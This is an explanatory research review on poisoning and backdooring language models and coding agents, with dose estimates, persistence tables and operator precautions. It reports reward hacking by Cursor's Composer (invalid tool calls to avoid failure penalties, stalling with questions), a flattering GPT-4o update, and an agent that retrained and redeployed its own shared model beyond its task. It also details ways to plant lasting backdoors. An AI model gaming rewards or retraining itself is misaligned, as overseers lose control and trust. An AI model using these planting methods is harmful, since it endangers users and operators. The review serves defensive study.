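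Syros and colleagues started with about 2,400 records of an agent solving coding tasks and added poisoned records. In these, the agent found a trigger in a file or search result and issued a harmful command. One command deleted the user's working files, another leaked every command the user typed, and a third gave the attacker remote access. For each poisoned record, they also included the clean original so that the model would learn to react only to the trigger. They trained adapters for two Qwen models, one with 4 billion weights and one with 9 billion.

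On tasks like those in the training data, the attack worked at least 86% of the time at the two higher doses they studied in detail. On unfamiliar software projects, the dose mattered far more:

| Poisoned records added | As a share of the clean records | Success on unfamiliar projects |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about 240 | Up to 10% | 0% |
| About 600 | 25% | 33% to 63% |
| About 1,200 | 50% | 84% to 95% |

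So a dose very close to 250 failed completely outside the training tasks. The experiment can't show whether the number of planted items or their share of the data was responsible, because the amount of clean data never changed. If the number matters, the small company's attacker would reach 600 items on day 120, but if the share matters, an attacker stuck at 2% would never reach the required share.

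Boisvert and colleagues' student agent looks far easier to poison, since poisoning only about 2% of its training data was enough. But the agent often followed the planted instruction even before fine-tuning, and its WebArena tests used the same set of simulated websites as its training. Syros and colleagues, by contrast, had to teach a response to a meaningless trigger and get that response to carry over to new projects.

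They also found that the attack depended on text few outsiders could plant, namely passages of the agent's private reasoning in which it recognised the trigger and decided to act. When they removed these passages from the poisoned records, success on unfamiliar projects fell from 95% to 1% for the smaller model and from 84% to zero for the larger. A stranger who emails a company can't write the assistant's reasoning for it, but could get the same result indirectly if the assistant obeyed a hidden instruction and wrote down its reasoning, and the operator then trained on the record.

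*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* compares two kinds of planted text, sample conversations in which an agent reacts to the trigger and ordinary documents that state the rule as a fact, such as a note about a routine software fix. When the trigger was a file path and the planted text made up 0.1% of the pretraining text, the attack succeeded 3.2% of the time with the conversations and 92.7% with the documents. The success rate also rose with model size, from 13.1% at 0.6 billion weights. A filter that looks for fake agent transcripts would miss the more effective poison because it reads like an ordinary internal memo.

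An ordinary test of quality may not reveal either attack. The poisoned pretraining left the agents about as capable as clean ones. Fine-tuning at first lowered the average score of Syros and colleagues' smaller model on a set of terminal tasks from 31.0% to 24.1%. A short round of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks, then raised it to 35.6%. The backdoor still worked, and a user choosing by score would have picked the poisoned model over the clean one.

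Changing the software around the model would not reliably disable the backdoor either. Syros and colleagues trained the backdoor on records from Claude Code, where it worked 97% of the time for the smaller model and 91% for the larger. Without further training, it worked 74% of the time for the smaller model and 77% for the larger in Pi, an open-source alternative, and 37% and 63% of the time, respectively, in OpenAI's Codex.

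### A dose estimate for the small company

The table converts the results of the closest experiments into days, assuming that the attacker's items reach training intact and affect the model as much as the researchers' samples did.

| Planted change | Source | Planted samples | Day reached at five a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor in a small adapter | *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* | 25 | 5 |
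| Switch to German after a trigger, in fine-tuning | Souly and colleagues | 50–90 | 10–18 |
| Gibberish after a trigger, in pretraining | Souly and colleagues | 250 | 50 |
| Harmful command on unfamiliar projects, about half the time | Syros and colleagues | 600 | 120, if number matters more than share |
| False belief that survives argument | Slocum and colleagues | 2,000–10,000 | 400–2,000 by count, 200–1,000 by tokens |

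These estimates leave out changes in the model's character because the number of planted texts would predict them poorly. How far such changes spread depends heavily on which layers the operator trains and on the voice of the training text.

The operator should assume that a simple triggered habit is possible well before day 50 if outsiders' text enters the loss unmasked. It is harder to estimate how long a false account number would take to learn. It might take only weeks, because it is less to learn than a new theory of baking and the question-and-answer step multiplies the attacker's examples. A firmly held belief that shapes the assistant's other work would probably take most of a year or longer. Email looks unlikely to teach the assistant a harmful action that works reliably in new situations, unless the operator also trains on records of what the assistant did after reading the email.

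None of these experiments trained a personal model night after night on ordinary mail or documents from outsiders. The experiments on false beliefs used ordinary-looking documents, but the researchers chose the whole training set and trained on it in a single run. In the experiments on changes of character and agents' commands, researchers mostly wrote or selected the fine-tuning data themselves, and in the pretraining study the poison was in web text. Boisvert and colleagues came closest to nightly training on outsiders' text, because their planted text reached training through an agent that read it, but they too fine-tuned only once, and they tested a general agent. Nightly training also puts clean updates between the planted items, which could weaken the effect as it builds up.

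An operator can replace much of this guesswork with a measurement. On a spare copy of the assistant, the operator can invent a supplier, send five harmless emails a day about it through the normal pipeline, and ask for the supplier's account number after every update. The day the copy first answers correctly without the emails in its context or notes is a far better estimate for that operator than day 50.

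## Poisoning through user feedback and the assistant's own outputs

An attacker who can rate an assistant's answers may be able to change the model without writing any of the text it learns to produce. Masking outsiders' words doesn't prevent this, because the assistant writes the answer and the rating only determines whether training makes that answer more or less likely. A model can also go wrong without an attacker if honest users reward the wrong things or the assistant trains on its own writing.

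### How a vote changes the weights

Suppose the office manager asks the small company's assistant to compare two suppliers and clicks thumbs-up on the answer. The operator stores the question x, the answer y and the vote f, which is 1 for thumbs-up and −1 for thumbs-down. One method of preference tuning, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), adjusts the weights to lower the average of

1 − σ(f·β·(r − z)), where r = log[p_new(y | x) / p_old(y | x)].

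p_new is the probability the model in training gives the whole answer, and p_old is the probability under a frozen earlier copy. σ squeezes any number into the range 0 to 1, with σ(0) = 0.5. The baseline z measures how far the model has moved from the old copy overall, and β sets how sensitive the loss is to changes in r.

With β = 1 and z = 0, a new vote starts at a loss of 0.5, because both copies give the answer the same probability. If training makes an upvoted answer ten times as likely, the loss falls to 0.09 and can't fall much further. A downvoted answer reaches the same loss when it becomes a tenth as likely.

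A user's vote applies to the whole answer, so if the assistant's reply contains a useful comparison and a false account number, one thumbs-up makes both more likely.

Some operators also treat users' actions as feedback, for example by counting a draft as approved if the user sends it unchanged. A fraudster can then influence the feedback without access to the thumbs-up button. If a fraudulent email leads the assistant to draft "I've updated the account" and the manager sends it unchanged, the manager unknowingly rewards the assistant for its mistake.

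### An attack that uses only prompts and votes

A malicious user can't upvote an answer the model never gives. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) got around this by asking the model to choose at random between a normal answer and a planted one, then rewarding the planted answer and penalising the normal one. Ordering the model to repeat the planted answer would have taught it less, because a model that always obeys such an order already gives the answer a probability near 1 in that context, and an upvote can hardly raise it.

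In the stronger version of the attack, the prompt also contained the ordinary question whose answer the attacker wanted to affect, such as what a "wag" (an animal invented for the experiment) is. Training then links the planted answer to the question, and part of that link can remain when someone later asks the question without the rest of the attacker's prompt.

When asked to choose at random, GPT-5 gave the planted answer 43% of the time and Qwen 2.5 7B gave it 47% of the time. Zephyr 7B, an older open model, included it in 68% of its replies, sometimes alongside other text. The researchers used GPT-5 only to check that the prompts worked. For the main experiments, they used KTO to train an adapter for Zephyr on 2,000 rated answers, of which 200 were the attacker's and the rest came from a public feedback dataset.

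| Planted change | Planted choice in two-option questions | Planted content in open-ended answers |
|---|---|---|
| An invented animal is real | Rose from 5% to 65% | No clear effect |
| False financial news | Rose from 34% to 81% | No clear effect |
| Code that skips a security check | Rose to 53% | 60% |

The insecure code turned off the check that confirms a website's identity. The 53% is close to the 50% expected from random guessing between two options, so the open-ended result is better evidence that this attack worked.

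The multiple-choice results overstate the attack's strength for the two false claims. Even with 2,000 planted votes among 5,000, the model went back to its earlier answers when the question was open-ended. In a preliminary test with 5,000 planted votes among 10,000, the planted content appeared in 16% of open-ended answers. A poster for the *LLM Hypnosis* workshop paper reports 11% for the invented animal and 8% for the financial news at high volume.

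The abstract of the 2026 workshop version of *LLM Hypnosis* nevertheless describes the effects as "durable knowledge-level updates". The experiments support this only weakly, since the model seldom produced the false claims unprompted and the researchers didn't train it further on clean feedback to see whether the changes lasted. A few hundred votes seem better at shifting a model between habits it already has, such as secure and insecure ways to write the same line of code, than at teaching it false claims. Hillel and colleagues draw a similar distinction, which also fits the finding by Slocum and colleagues that planting a false belief usually takes thousands of documents.

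Mixing the planted votes with ordinary ones gave little protection in the multiple-choice tests. With 100 planted votes among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false financial news 73% of the time. The researchers suggest this is because the planted votes all push the weights in the same direction, while ordinary feedback concerns other subjects and doesn't counteract them. The model's score on a short test of general knowledge hardly changed.

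The size of the effect depended heavily on the training method. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers to the same question, one preferred to the other. With the same planted material, the effect under DPO was only 11% in multiple-choice tests and 5% in open-ended ones. The paper calls this comparable to KTO, but 11% is far below KTO's 65%.

This attack mainly threatens models that many customers share, because someone with accounts on a shared service could cast 200 votes in a day. A stranger who emails the small company cannot vote at all. The false "not spam" reports sent to Gmail show that attackers will vote in bulk if they expect to gain from it. An operator can look for prompts that contain the answer the user then votes for, and leave those votes out of training. This would also discard some honest feedback, such as votes from users who paste in a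 paragraph and ask for a lighter edit.

### Live training at Cursor, with no attacker

Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, trains two of its models on the reactions of people using them. One of them, Tab, suggests a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the training with a simplified reward of 0.75 for a suggestion the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

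0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

Training therefore favours showing a suggestion only when it has more than a 25% chance of acceptance. The real reward also accounts for the suggestion's size and possible jumps to other parts of the code. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, with a 28% higher acceptance rate.

The method works best on reactions to the current version of the model, so Cursor has to release new versions quickly. For Tab, releasing a version and collecting data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours. Small operators can build something similar. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source implementation that records a rejection if the user doesn't press the Tab key within ten seconds, even if the user has only stopped to answer the phone.

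In March 2026 Cursor described the same approach for Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. According to *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, the company can release a new version as often as every five hours. In each cycle it collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, turns users' reactions into rewards and adjusts all the weights. It then runs the new version through its test suites, including its own benchmark, CursorBench, and deploys it if there are no significant regressions.

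In live comparisons, Composer's edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the user's code, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. But the training produced two cases of reward hacking.

Composer reads files and runs programs by issuing commands called tool calls. Cursor at first discarded any training example with an invalid tool call. Composer learned to issue invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because this let it avoid the penalty for failing. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as bad outcomes.

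In the second case, part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions. This was harder to spot because asking questions is often desirable. Asking a question scored zero, like showing nothing under the simplified Tab reward, and zero beats the negative expected score of a risky edit. The reward never penalized asking too many questions, so the rate of edits would have fallen steeply if Cursor had not noticed the problem through its monitoring and changed the reward.

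Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are easier to catch with live users than in simulated tests, because people trying to get work done will object. That is plausible for missing edits and broken commands, but users can't object to a flaw they don't notice. Website code that skips an identity check usually runs without trouble, so it could stay in the user's project and count as a success. Users may also reward what they enjoy, as OpenAI found in 2025 when it withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered people.

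Neither of Cursor's posts reports a deliberate attack or describes a limit on one account's influence, though the company may have such limits. Cursor says it needs large batches because the rewards are noisy, and large batches probably reduce any one user's influence. But it is also exploring versions of Composer tailored to particular organisations. If a model were trained on interactions with only 50 programmers, one careless or malicious programmer would have much more influence.

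### When the assistant trains on its own writing

An assistant's own answers may become its training data even if nobody votes on them. The operator may save old conversations for replay, or the assistant may write the question-and-answer pairs for the nightly update.

Training an assistant on its own answers changes little on average if the answers contain no new information and the operator doesn't select among them. If the assistant recommends supplier A in 60 of 100 answers, training on all 100 teaches it to recommend A 60% of the time, which it already does.

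Training an assistant on the answers its users accept can turn a mild preference into a strong one. Suppose an assistant recommends supplier A in 60 of 100 answers. Staff know A, so they accept 90% of those answers and 60% of the others. The operator keeps 54 answers that recommend A and 24 that don't, so A's share of the training data is 69%. If the model learns to match that share and staff keep accepting answers at the same rates, the share reaches 77% after the second round and 92% after the fifth. This can happen without an attack, even if staff have never compared the suppliers. An attacker could start the same process by making A look slightly more familiar.

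An agent can also become less safe because of how its training examples are selected. If it keeps only records of completed tasks, it will keep few examples of refusing a harmful request, because a refusal doesn't complete the task. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested agents that improve themselves and called the resulting harm "misevolution". They found that models trained on data they had generated tended to become less safe, even though nobody had planted anything harmful.

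A similar problem appeared in agents whose weights stayed fixed. One coding agent refused almost all harmful requests at first, but only about half after it built up a memory of its earlier work. An operator who later trains on that memory might carry the change into the weights. Keeping some examples of correct refusals in every update is an easy precaution, but it protects only the kinds of refusal the operator thought to include.

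Researchers are building systems that give models more control over their own training. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that reads new material and writes a "self-edit", which can contain training examples and the settings for the update. *SIA-W* describes an agent that first improves its surrounding software, then updates its weights using feedback on its tasks. On LawBench, a set of legal tasks, the agent scored 16 percentage points higher when it did both than when it only improved the software.

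Letting a model choose its own training settings could help a poisoner, because a higher learning rate can reduce the number of planted samples an attack needs. If planted text can influence the self-edit, it might also influence how strongly the model trains on it. The operator should therefore set the learning rate and the number of training passes itself, rather than let the model choose them.

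### Traits that spread through unrelated text

A model can pass a trait to another model through text that seems unrelated to the trait. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) told a "teacher" model, GPT-4.1 nano, that it loved owls and had it write lists of numbers. They removed everything except the numbers and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of these samples. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%.

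Harmful traits spread as well. In another test, the teacher was a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code. The researchers filtered out numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666, but the student still gave misaligned answers to nearly 10% of open-ended questions. Students of ordinary teachers did so less than 1% of the time.

The effect mostly disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models. A toy model with two weights, a and b, helps explain this. Its answers about numbers depend on a + b, and its preference for owls depends only on b. The teacher's b goes up by 1, so its number answers go up by 1. A student that starts with the original weights can match those answers by raising a and b by 0.5 each, which is what gradient training does because both weights affect the answers equally. The student now has half the teacher's added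 preference for owls, although it never trained on anything about them.

Cloud and colleagues proved a more general result for one small training step. In a simplified form, let d be the difference between the teacher's weights and the student's, and let J record how much each output changes when each weight changes. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jd, and a step towards matching them moves the student's weights in the direction JᵀJd. The overlap between that step and d is

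dᵀJᵀJd = |Jd|² ≥ 0,

so the step never leads away from the teacher, whatever the text is about. The proof covers a student that starts from the same weights as the teacher did. It doesn't predict how much of a trait will spread over thousands of steps.

This matters when the small company cleans up after an attack. Suppose a poisoned version of the assistant has written ten question-and-answer pairs for each of the 250 nightly items. After four nights there are 10,000 pairs, as many samples as in the owl experiment, and most of them concern holidays, furniture and other harmless subjects. If the company deletes the attacker's emails but trains a fresh copy of the base model on the remaining pairs, some of the planted preference might return, even if the company filters out every pair that contains the supplier's name.

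The company can reduce the risk by writing the pairs with a frozen model that has never trained on the company's mail, and by recording which version wrote each pair. Judging by the experiments, a model from another family might be safer still.

An outside attacker would find this route difficult. Sending 10,000 samples at five a day would take 2,000 days, and the attacker would need a model built on the same base model as the company's. That base may be easy to guess if the company uses a popular open model. An attacker could more plausibly publish a large, innocent-looking dataset and wait for operators to download it.

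### Agents that retrain their own model

In all these loops, the operator decides when to train. *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, a September 2026 report by the security company Irregular, describes an agent that started an update by itself during routine maintenance.

Irregular used one open model to power both an application that translated plain English into an invented query language called kelp and a coding agent that maintained the application. At first the application got none of the test queries right. The researchers told the agent that users were getting incorrect outputs and asked it to fix the problem, without mentioning training or deployment. The agent traced the errors to the shared model, fine-tuned it and installed the new version, which then powered both the application and future instances of the agent.

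The agent could do this because the experimental set-up gave it access to the weights, the training tools and the means of deployment. Agents were more likely to propose fine-tuning when they had the tools and weights, and less likely when the application had an obvious software fix. Capable models sometimes proposed it even when nothing in the task or the code suggested it, but they completed the whole update less reliably. The experiments show that an agent can do this, but they are weak evidence of how often it would happen in an ordinary company.

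Irregular also showed that such an update can do damage beyond the original repair. In one demonstration, a retrained model absorbed sensitive information and could later reproduce it without access to the source. In another, retraining removed a refusal the model had learned. Each change affected every service and agent that used the shared model.

None of this required an attacker, but an attacker could exploit it. Suppose the small company lets a maintenance agent read complaints about the assistant. A fraudster could complain that the assistant keeps giving the wrong account number for a supplier, and supply a "correct" one. If the agent treated this as a fault in the model and trained it on the new number, the false number would bypass the selection program, the mask and any limit on outsiders' items in the nightly batch.

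An instruction not to run training would be a weak safeguard if the agent still had the permissions needed to do it. The company can instead give the agent read-only access to the weights and configure the server to load only versions that have passed the normal update process. The agent could still propose retraining, but a person would have to approve the data and start the run.

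## Testing whether poisoning survives later updates

Suppose the attacker who sends five items a day stops on day 50. The small company doesn't know about the attack and keeps training its assistant every night, now on 250 genuine items. These clean updates might remove the planted behaviour, in which case the company only has to wait. Otherwise, the attack could affect the assistant for as long as the company keeps building on the same weights.

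Researchers have found that later updates remove some poisoning but not all of it. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2026) planted two backdoors in separate copies of one model. A single round of clean training removed the first backdoor completely, but the second still worked every time after two rounds.

### Measuring what remains

If S(0) is the attack success rate when the planting stops and S(k) is the rate after k clean updates, persistence is

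R(k) = S(k) / S(0).

Cui and colleagues measure persistence by dividing an attack's success rate after clean training by its success rate before. This ratio can mislead on its own. One attack they tested worked on 53% of prompts at first and 52% after two rounds of clean training, so its persistence was 98% even though it failed on almost half the prompts throughout.

Measured persistence also depends on how often an unpoisoned version gives the attacker's answer. In the earlier example, the count of those answers fell from 30 to 10, so persistence appears to be 33%. But if an unpoisoned version gives that answer 4 times, the number due to poisoning fell from 26 to 6, and persistence is 23%.

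*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* counts a prompt as a success if at least one of 32 attempts works, which can hide a decline in the attack's success rate. If each attempt independently has a 20% chance of working, 99.9% of prompts will count as successes. If clean training cuts that chance to 8%, 93% still will. An operator should therefore also record the success rate per attempt.

### Why clean training erases some backdoors

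The gradient of a loss records how fast the loss would rise if each weight increased slightly. Training moves the weights in the opposite direction. Let g_c be the gradient for a batch of clean text, and g_b the gradient for the backdoor, meaning the loss on prompts that contain the trigger, with the attacker's answer treated as correct. A small clean training step of size η changes the backdoor's loss by about

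−η g_b · g_c = −η |g_b| |g_c| cos φ.

The last factor, cos φ, is the gradient similarity, which ranges from −1 to 1. Training on the clean text strengthens the backdoor when cos φ is positive, weakens it when cos φ is negative, and mostly leaves it unchanged when cos φ is near zero.

Small conflicts add up over many steps. If η |g_b| |g_c| is 0.01 and the similarity stays at −0.2, each step raises the backdoor's loss by 0.002, and 1,000 steps raise it by 2. The probability of a one-token planted answer would then fall from 0.9 to 0.12. With a similarity of zero, it would stay near 0.9.

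This suggests that the subject of the clean text matters more than its quantity, as it did for rare words in SpamBayes. For example, training on a genuine invoice from a supplier directly counters a false account number for that supplier, because making the right number more likely in that context makes the wrong one less likely.

### A trigger chosen to survive

Cui and colleagues considered people who download a poisoned model and fine-tune it for their own purposes. They trained two Qwen models and a Llama model, each with 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights, to label film reviews as positive or negative. If a review ended with the trigger, the model would refuse to answer.

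They then fine-tuned each model on clean data in two rounds, first on reviews and then on programming and maths problems mixed with more reviews. Each cell below gives the attack success rate at release, after the first round and after the second.

| Model | Simple trigger of rare tokens | Trigger optimised only to work at release | Trigger optimised for gradient similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 0.5 billion weights | 100%, 70%, under 30% | 100%, 91%, 15% | 100%, 100%, 99% |
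| Qwen, 1.5 billion weights | 46%, 0%, 0% | 100%, 4%, 17% | 100%, 100%, 100% |
| Llama, 1 billion weights | 87%, 4%, 2% | 100%, 77%, 29% | 100%, 100%, 100% |

According to the paper's introduction, representative attacks lose 50% to 70% of their effect over several rounds. In the two larger models, however, the simple trigger lost almost all of its effect in the first round.

A program made the lasting trigger by repeatedly swapping tokens and keeping the swaps that brought the gradients for triggered and clean reviews closer together. In the comparison the researchers highlight, the simple trigger had a gradient similarity of 0.20, and its success rate fell from 100% to 70%. The lasting trigger had a similarity of 0.60, and its success rate stayed at 100%.

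A similarity of 0.20 is still positive, so the approximation above would predict a slight strengthening. But that approximation holds only for small steps. For a whole round of training, Cui and colleagues derive a limit:

new backdoor loss ≤ old backdoor loss + (β/2)Δ² − vΔG cos φ.

Here Δ is the largest distance the weights can move, G is the largest possible gradient, and β and v are positive constants. The squared term grows faster than the last one as updates get bigger, so a slight similarity may not be enough to protect the backdoor. This is only an upper limit, and it assumes that the model does not get worse at the clean task.

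Two triggers are too few to show how much similarity a backdoor needs. The table's middle column is better evidence that similarity matters, because the triggers there were also optimised and worked perfectly at release, but mostly faded.

### How replay can preserve a backdoor

Replay is meant to stop a model from forgetting, and it can preserve a backdoor for the same reason. When Cui and colleagues left film reviews out of the second round, the lasting backdoor's success rate in the larger Qwen model fell to 67%, and the model's accuracy on clean reviews fell to 81%. When they replayed clean reviews, the backdoor worked 100% of the time and accuracy was 88%.

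The replayed reviews preserved the backdoor even though none of them contained the trigger, because the attacker had chosen a trigger whose gradient resembled theirs. Freezing part of the model also kept the backdoor at 100%, and it cut the model's score on programming problems from 46% to 10%.

The small company therefore can't assume that replaying old data is safe, even after removing every planted item from it. But the effect probably depends on which data it replays. Old invoices that show the supplier's real account number should weaken a false one the assistant has learned.

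The attacker in this study had advantages that a stranger emailing the company would lack. They could compute the model's gradients, search for a trigger, train the model and release it only once the backdoor worked. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) describes a similar attack on programming agents. The attacker, who again must control the model, keeps the trigger fixed and trains an adapter to make the backdoor more compatible with later gradients.

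The more realistic danger for the company is downloading a base model that someone has already poisoned in this way. Its nightly updates change only the adapter, so they would leave the poisoned base weights unchanged and could at best mask the backdoor.

### Hiding a backdoor in weights that seldom change

An attacker can also look for weights that later training will hardly change. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning*, Guo, Kumar and Tourani (2025) studied classifiers that learn a series of tasks, such as telling two kinds of picture apart and then another two. They planted three older types of backdoor in the first task. One failed by the second task, one by the third and one by the fourth.

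Each task relied on mostly different neurons, the small units that make up a network, and the neurons most important to one task changed little during later ones. In one test, the weights of 200 important neurons changed by an average of 0.05, compared with 0.36 for 200 neurons chosen at random.

In the "latent" attack, the attacker controls training for a single task, finds the neurons that matter most to that task and ties the trigger to them. All later training is clean. Across 36 combinations of network, dataset and learning method, the attack success rate averaged about 90% and never fell below 82%. Tying the trigger to random neurons instead made the attack fail from the second task onwards.

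The learning methods included some that penalise changes to important weights and others that replay old data. Neither kind removed the backdoor. A second attack, called "blind", did about as well, but it alters the code that calculates the loss, so it can plant the backdoor again in every task. Its success is therefore weaker evidence that a backdoor survives clean training.

Most of these tests used small image classifiers. The one test on text used BERT, an older language model, to classify newsgroup posts over ten tasks. Adding the name of a baseball player, Ray Lankford, to hockey posts made the model classify them as baseball 93.4% of the time on average, and 85% of the time after the last task. The learning method in that test activated a different set of neurons for each task, which probably helped the backdoor survive. An adapter trained nightly has no such separation, and a stranger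 who sends an email can't choose which of the adapter's weights it will change.

### What safety training removes

Much of the earlier work tested whether a backdoor would survive safety training, which teaches a model to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. In the best-known study, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues fine-tuned models to write vulnerable code when a trigger was present. The backdoors survived reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers.

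Hubinger and colleagues planted their backdoors by fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) pointed out that it is unclear whether a real attacker would get that kind of access, so they put the poison in the pretraining data, where an outsider might plausibly plant it. They pretrained models with 600 million to 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned, and then trained the models as chatbots on clean data.

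Three of the four attacks still had a measurable effect afterwards. One trigger still made models write gibberish, on up to 100% of prompts, and another still made them reveal the text in their context. The third attack, which had no trigger, taught models to favour one product over a rival or to give a wrong answer to a factual comparison, and the bias remained for anyone who asked. This attack is the closest to what a vendor might want from the small company's assistant. The researchers measured the bias by checking which of two sentences the model assigned a higher probability, so the test doesn't measure how often the model would recommend the product unprompted.

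Safety training defeated the fourth attack, which was meant to make models comply with harmful requests. Going by the gradient argument, this is probably because safety training contains many harmful requests paired with refusals, which conflict directly with the planted behaviour, but little about gibberish or printers. Zhang and colleagues suggest another possible reason, that their models weren't capable enough to learn the attack properly. The trigger still had an effect, often making the poisoned models write incoherent text.

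The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar case, in which attackers fine-tuned models to obey harmful requests that contained a short trigger. Simple safety retraining removed this backdoor. Even when the trigger was present, the harmful request dominated the model's internal activity, so training the model to refuse such requests also overwrote its response to the trigger. Researchers made the backdoor last longer by placing whole sentences at both ends of the prompt as triggers.

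Since 2024, researchers have tested longer and more realistic training sequences. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, the largest model's backdoor survived all three stages of clean agent training. When the trigger was an ordinary file path, the attack worked at least once in 32 attempts on 92.0% of prompts after the first stage, 91.3% after the second and 92.7% after the third. The rates for a trigger made of rare characters were much lower, at 13.1%, 13.8% and 10.5%.

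The backdoor had seemed weak before the first of those stages because the model hadn't yet learned the format of users' instructions. Clean training then taught it that format without correcting the planted rule. A low score can therefore mean that a model has learned the planted rule but can't yet act on it. An operator who changes the format of prompts or training examples should repeat old tests, even those that the assistant passed.

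*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* also tested whether its English-to-German backdoor survived further training. Once the attack worked almost every time, the researchers continued pretraining on clean text alone for at least 1,700 more steps. The success rate fell slowly, and how fast it fell depended on how they had mixed the poison into the earlier batches. One backdoor faded faster than another at first but was stronger after 3,000 steps, so measuring only once, early on, would have given the wrong ranking.

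Results vary just as widely for agents that have learned a backdoor through fine-tuning. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reports outcomes ranging from complete erasure of the backdoor to full persistence after further fine-tuning.

### When clean data only hides the behaviour

A planted behaviour can stop appearing in ordinary tests but still appear in narrower settings. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o the same insecure-code training as in *Emergent Misalignment*, then fine-tuned it on up to 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations. Afterwards, the model almost never misbehaved on standard test questions. When they asked it to answer in the form of a Python string, which resembles the code it had trained on, it misbehaved about ten times as often.

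That was still only 0.41% of answers, so the later training had removed nearly all the damage. For the small company, 10,000 examples would be 40 nights of raw items, or four nights of generated question-and-answer pairs.

Mixing the same kinds of data in one training run worked much less well. When insecure code made up 20% of the mixture, GPT-4o looked well behaved on the standard questions but misbehaved in 22.3% of its answers in the Python format. Operators should therefore include test prompts that resemble the suspicious training text.

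### When clean data strengthens the poison

Under some conditions, clean data can make a backdoor work when it would otherwise fail. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a Qwen model with 8 billion weights to answer only in German, and had it continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German. A fresh copy of the model fine-tuned on 5,000 of these lists never answered Michael in German.

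They then mixed the same 5,000 poisoned lists with 100,000 clean ones, which the model had written for other users without the instruction. The resulting copy answered Michael's ordinary questions in German 72.0% of the time and answered everyone else in English. Training for the same number of steps on the poisoned lists alone had no effect, so longer training wasn't the reason. Even training on twenty times as many poisoned lists, without clean ones, produced German at most 4.0% of the time.

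This happens because every poisoned example has two features, a number task and the name Michael, and either could account for the German. Training links German mainly to the task, which takes a smaller change to the weights than linking it to the name. That link has no effect in ordinary conversation, where nobody asks for numbers. When the training data also includes clean number lists, the task can no longer account for the German, which leaves only the name.

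Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple model. The share of the trait that appears when someone mentions the trigger is

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)),

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the clean tasks resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c measure how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger. With the paper's illustrative values of 50 and 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give 3%. Adding 5,000 closely matching clean examples raises this to 63%, and adding 100,000 raises it to 76%. If the clean data is unrelated, q is 0 and the figure stays at 3%.

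The experiments mostly fit this pattern. When general instruction data replaced the clean number lists, the model produced no German. Removing the names from every example also eliminated the effect in all nine set-ups. Even with 100,000 clean lists, the model needed about 500 poisoned ones to show the effect.

The effect also appeared without a teacher model. The researchers trained the Qwen model on 600 examples in which it gave Michael bird names that went out of use long ago. It then wrote like someone from the 19th century in at most 10% of its answers to him. Adding 20,000 examples with current bird names raised that share to 71.9%.

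For the small company, a supplier's name could have the same role as Michael. If an attacker plants odd payment terms in one supplier's invoices, similar invoices from other suppliers could teach the assistant that the terms belong only to that supplier. Genuine invoices from that supplier would make the difference less clear. An operator who trains a test copy only on suspicious items might therefore see no effect and wrongly clear them, so the test should include the ordinary mail that would arrive with them.

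Clarke and colleagues mixed the clean data into the same training run as the poison and didn't test clean training afterwards, so their result isn't evidence that waiting makes a backdoor stronger. Their language experiments also used only two fairly small models.

### Why the results differ

| Study and planted behaviour | Who plants it, and when | Clean training | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
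| Cui and colleagues, simple trigger | Someone who trains the model before release | Film reviews | 0% to 70% of the original effect |
| Cui and colleagues, optimised trigger | The same, after searching for a lasting trigger | Film reviews, then code and maths with replay | 99% to 100% of the original effect |
| Guo and colleagues, latent backdoor | Someone who controls training for one task | All the later tasks | About 90% success on average |
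| *Sleeper Agents*, vulnerable code | Researchers, by fine-tuning | Safety training | The backdoor stays active |
| Zhang and colleagues, gibberish | Someone who adds text to the pretraining data | Chatbot and safety training | Up to 100% success |
| Zhang and colleagues, harmful requests | The same | The same | No clear rise in unsafe answers |
| *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, file path | Someone who adds text to the pretraining data | Three stages of agent training | 92.7% success within 32 attempts |
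| Dubiński and colleagues, insecure code | Researchers, by fine-tuning | 10,000 conversations | 0.41% misbehaviour on prompts that resemble the code |
| Clarke and colleagues, German for Michael | Researchers, by fine-tuning | 100,000 clean lists in the same run | 72% success, compared with 0% without them |

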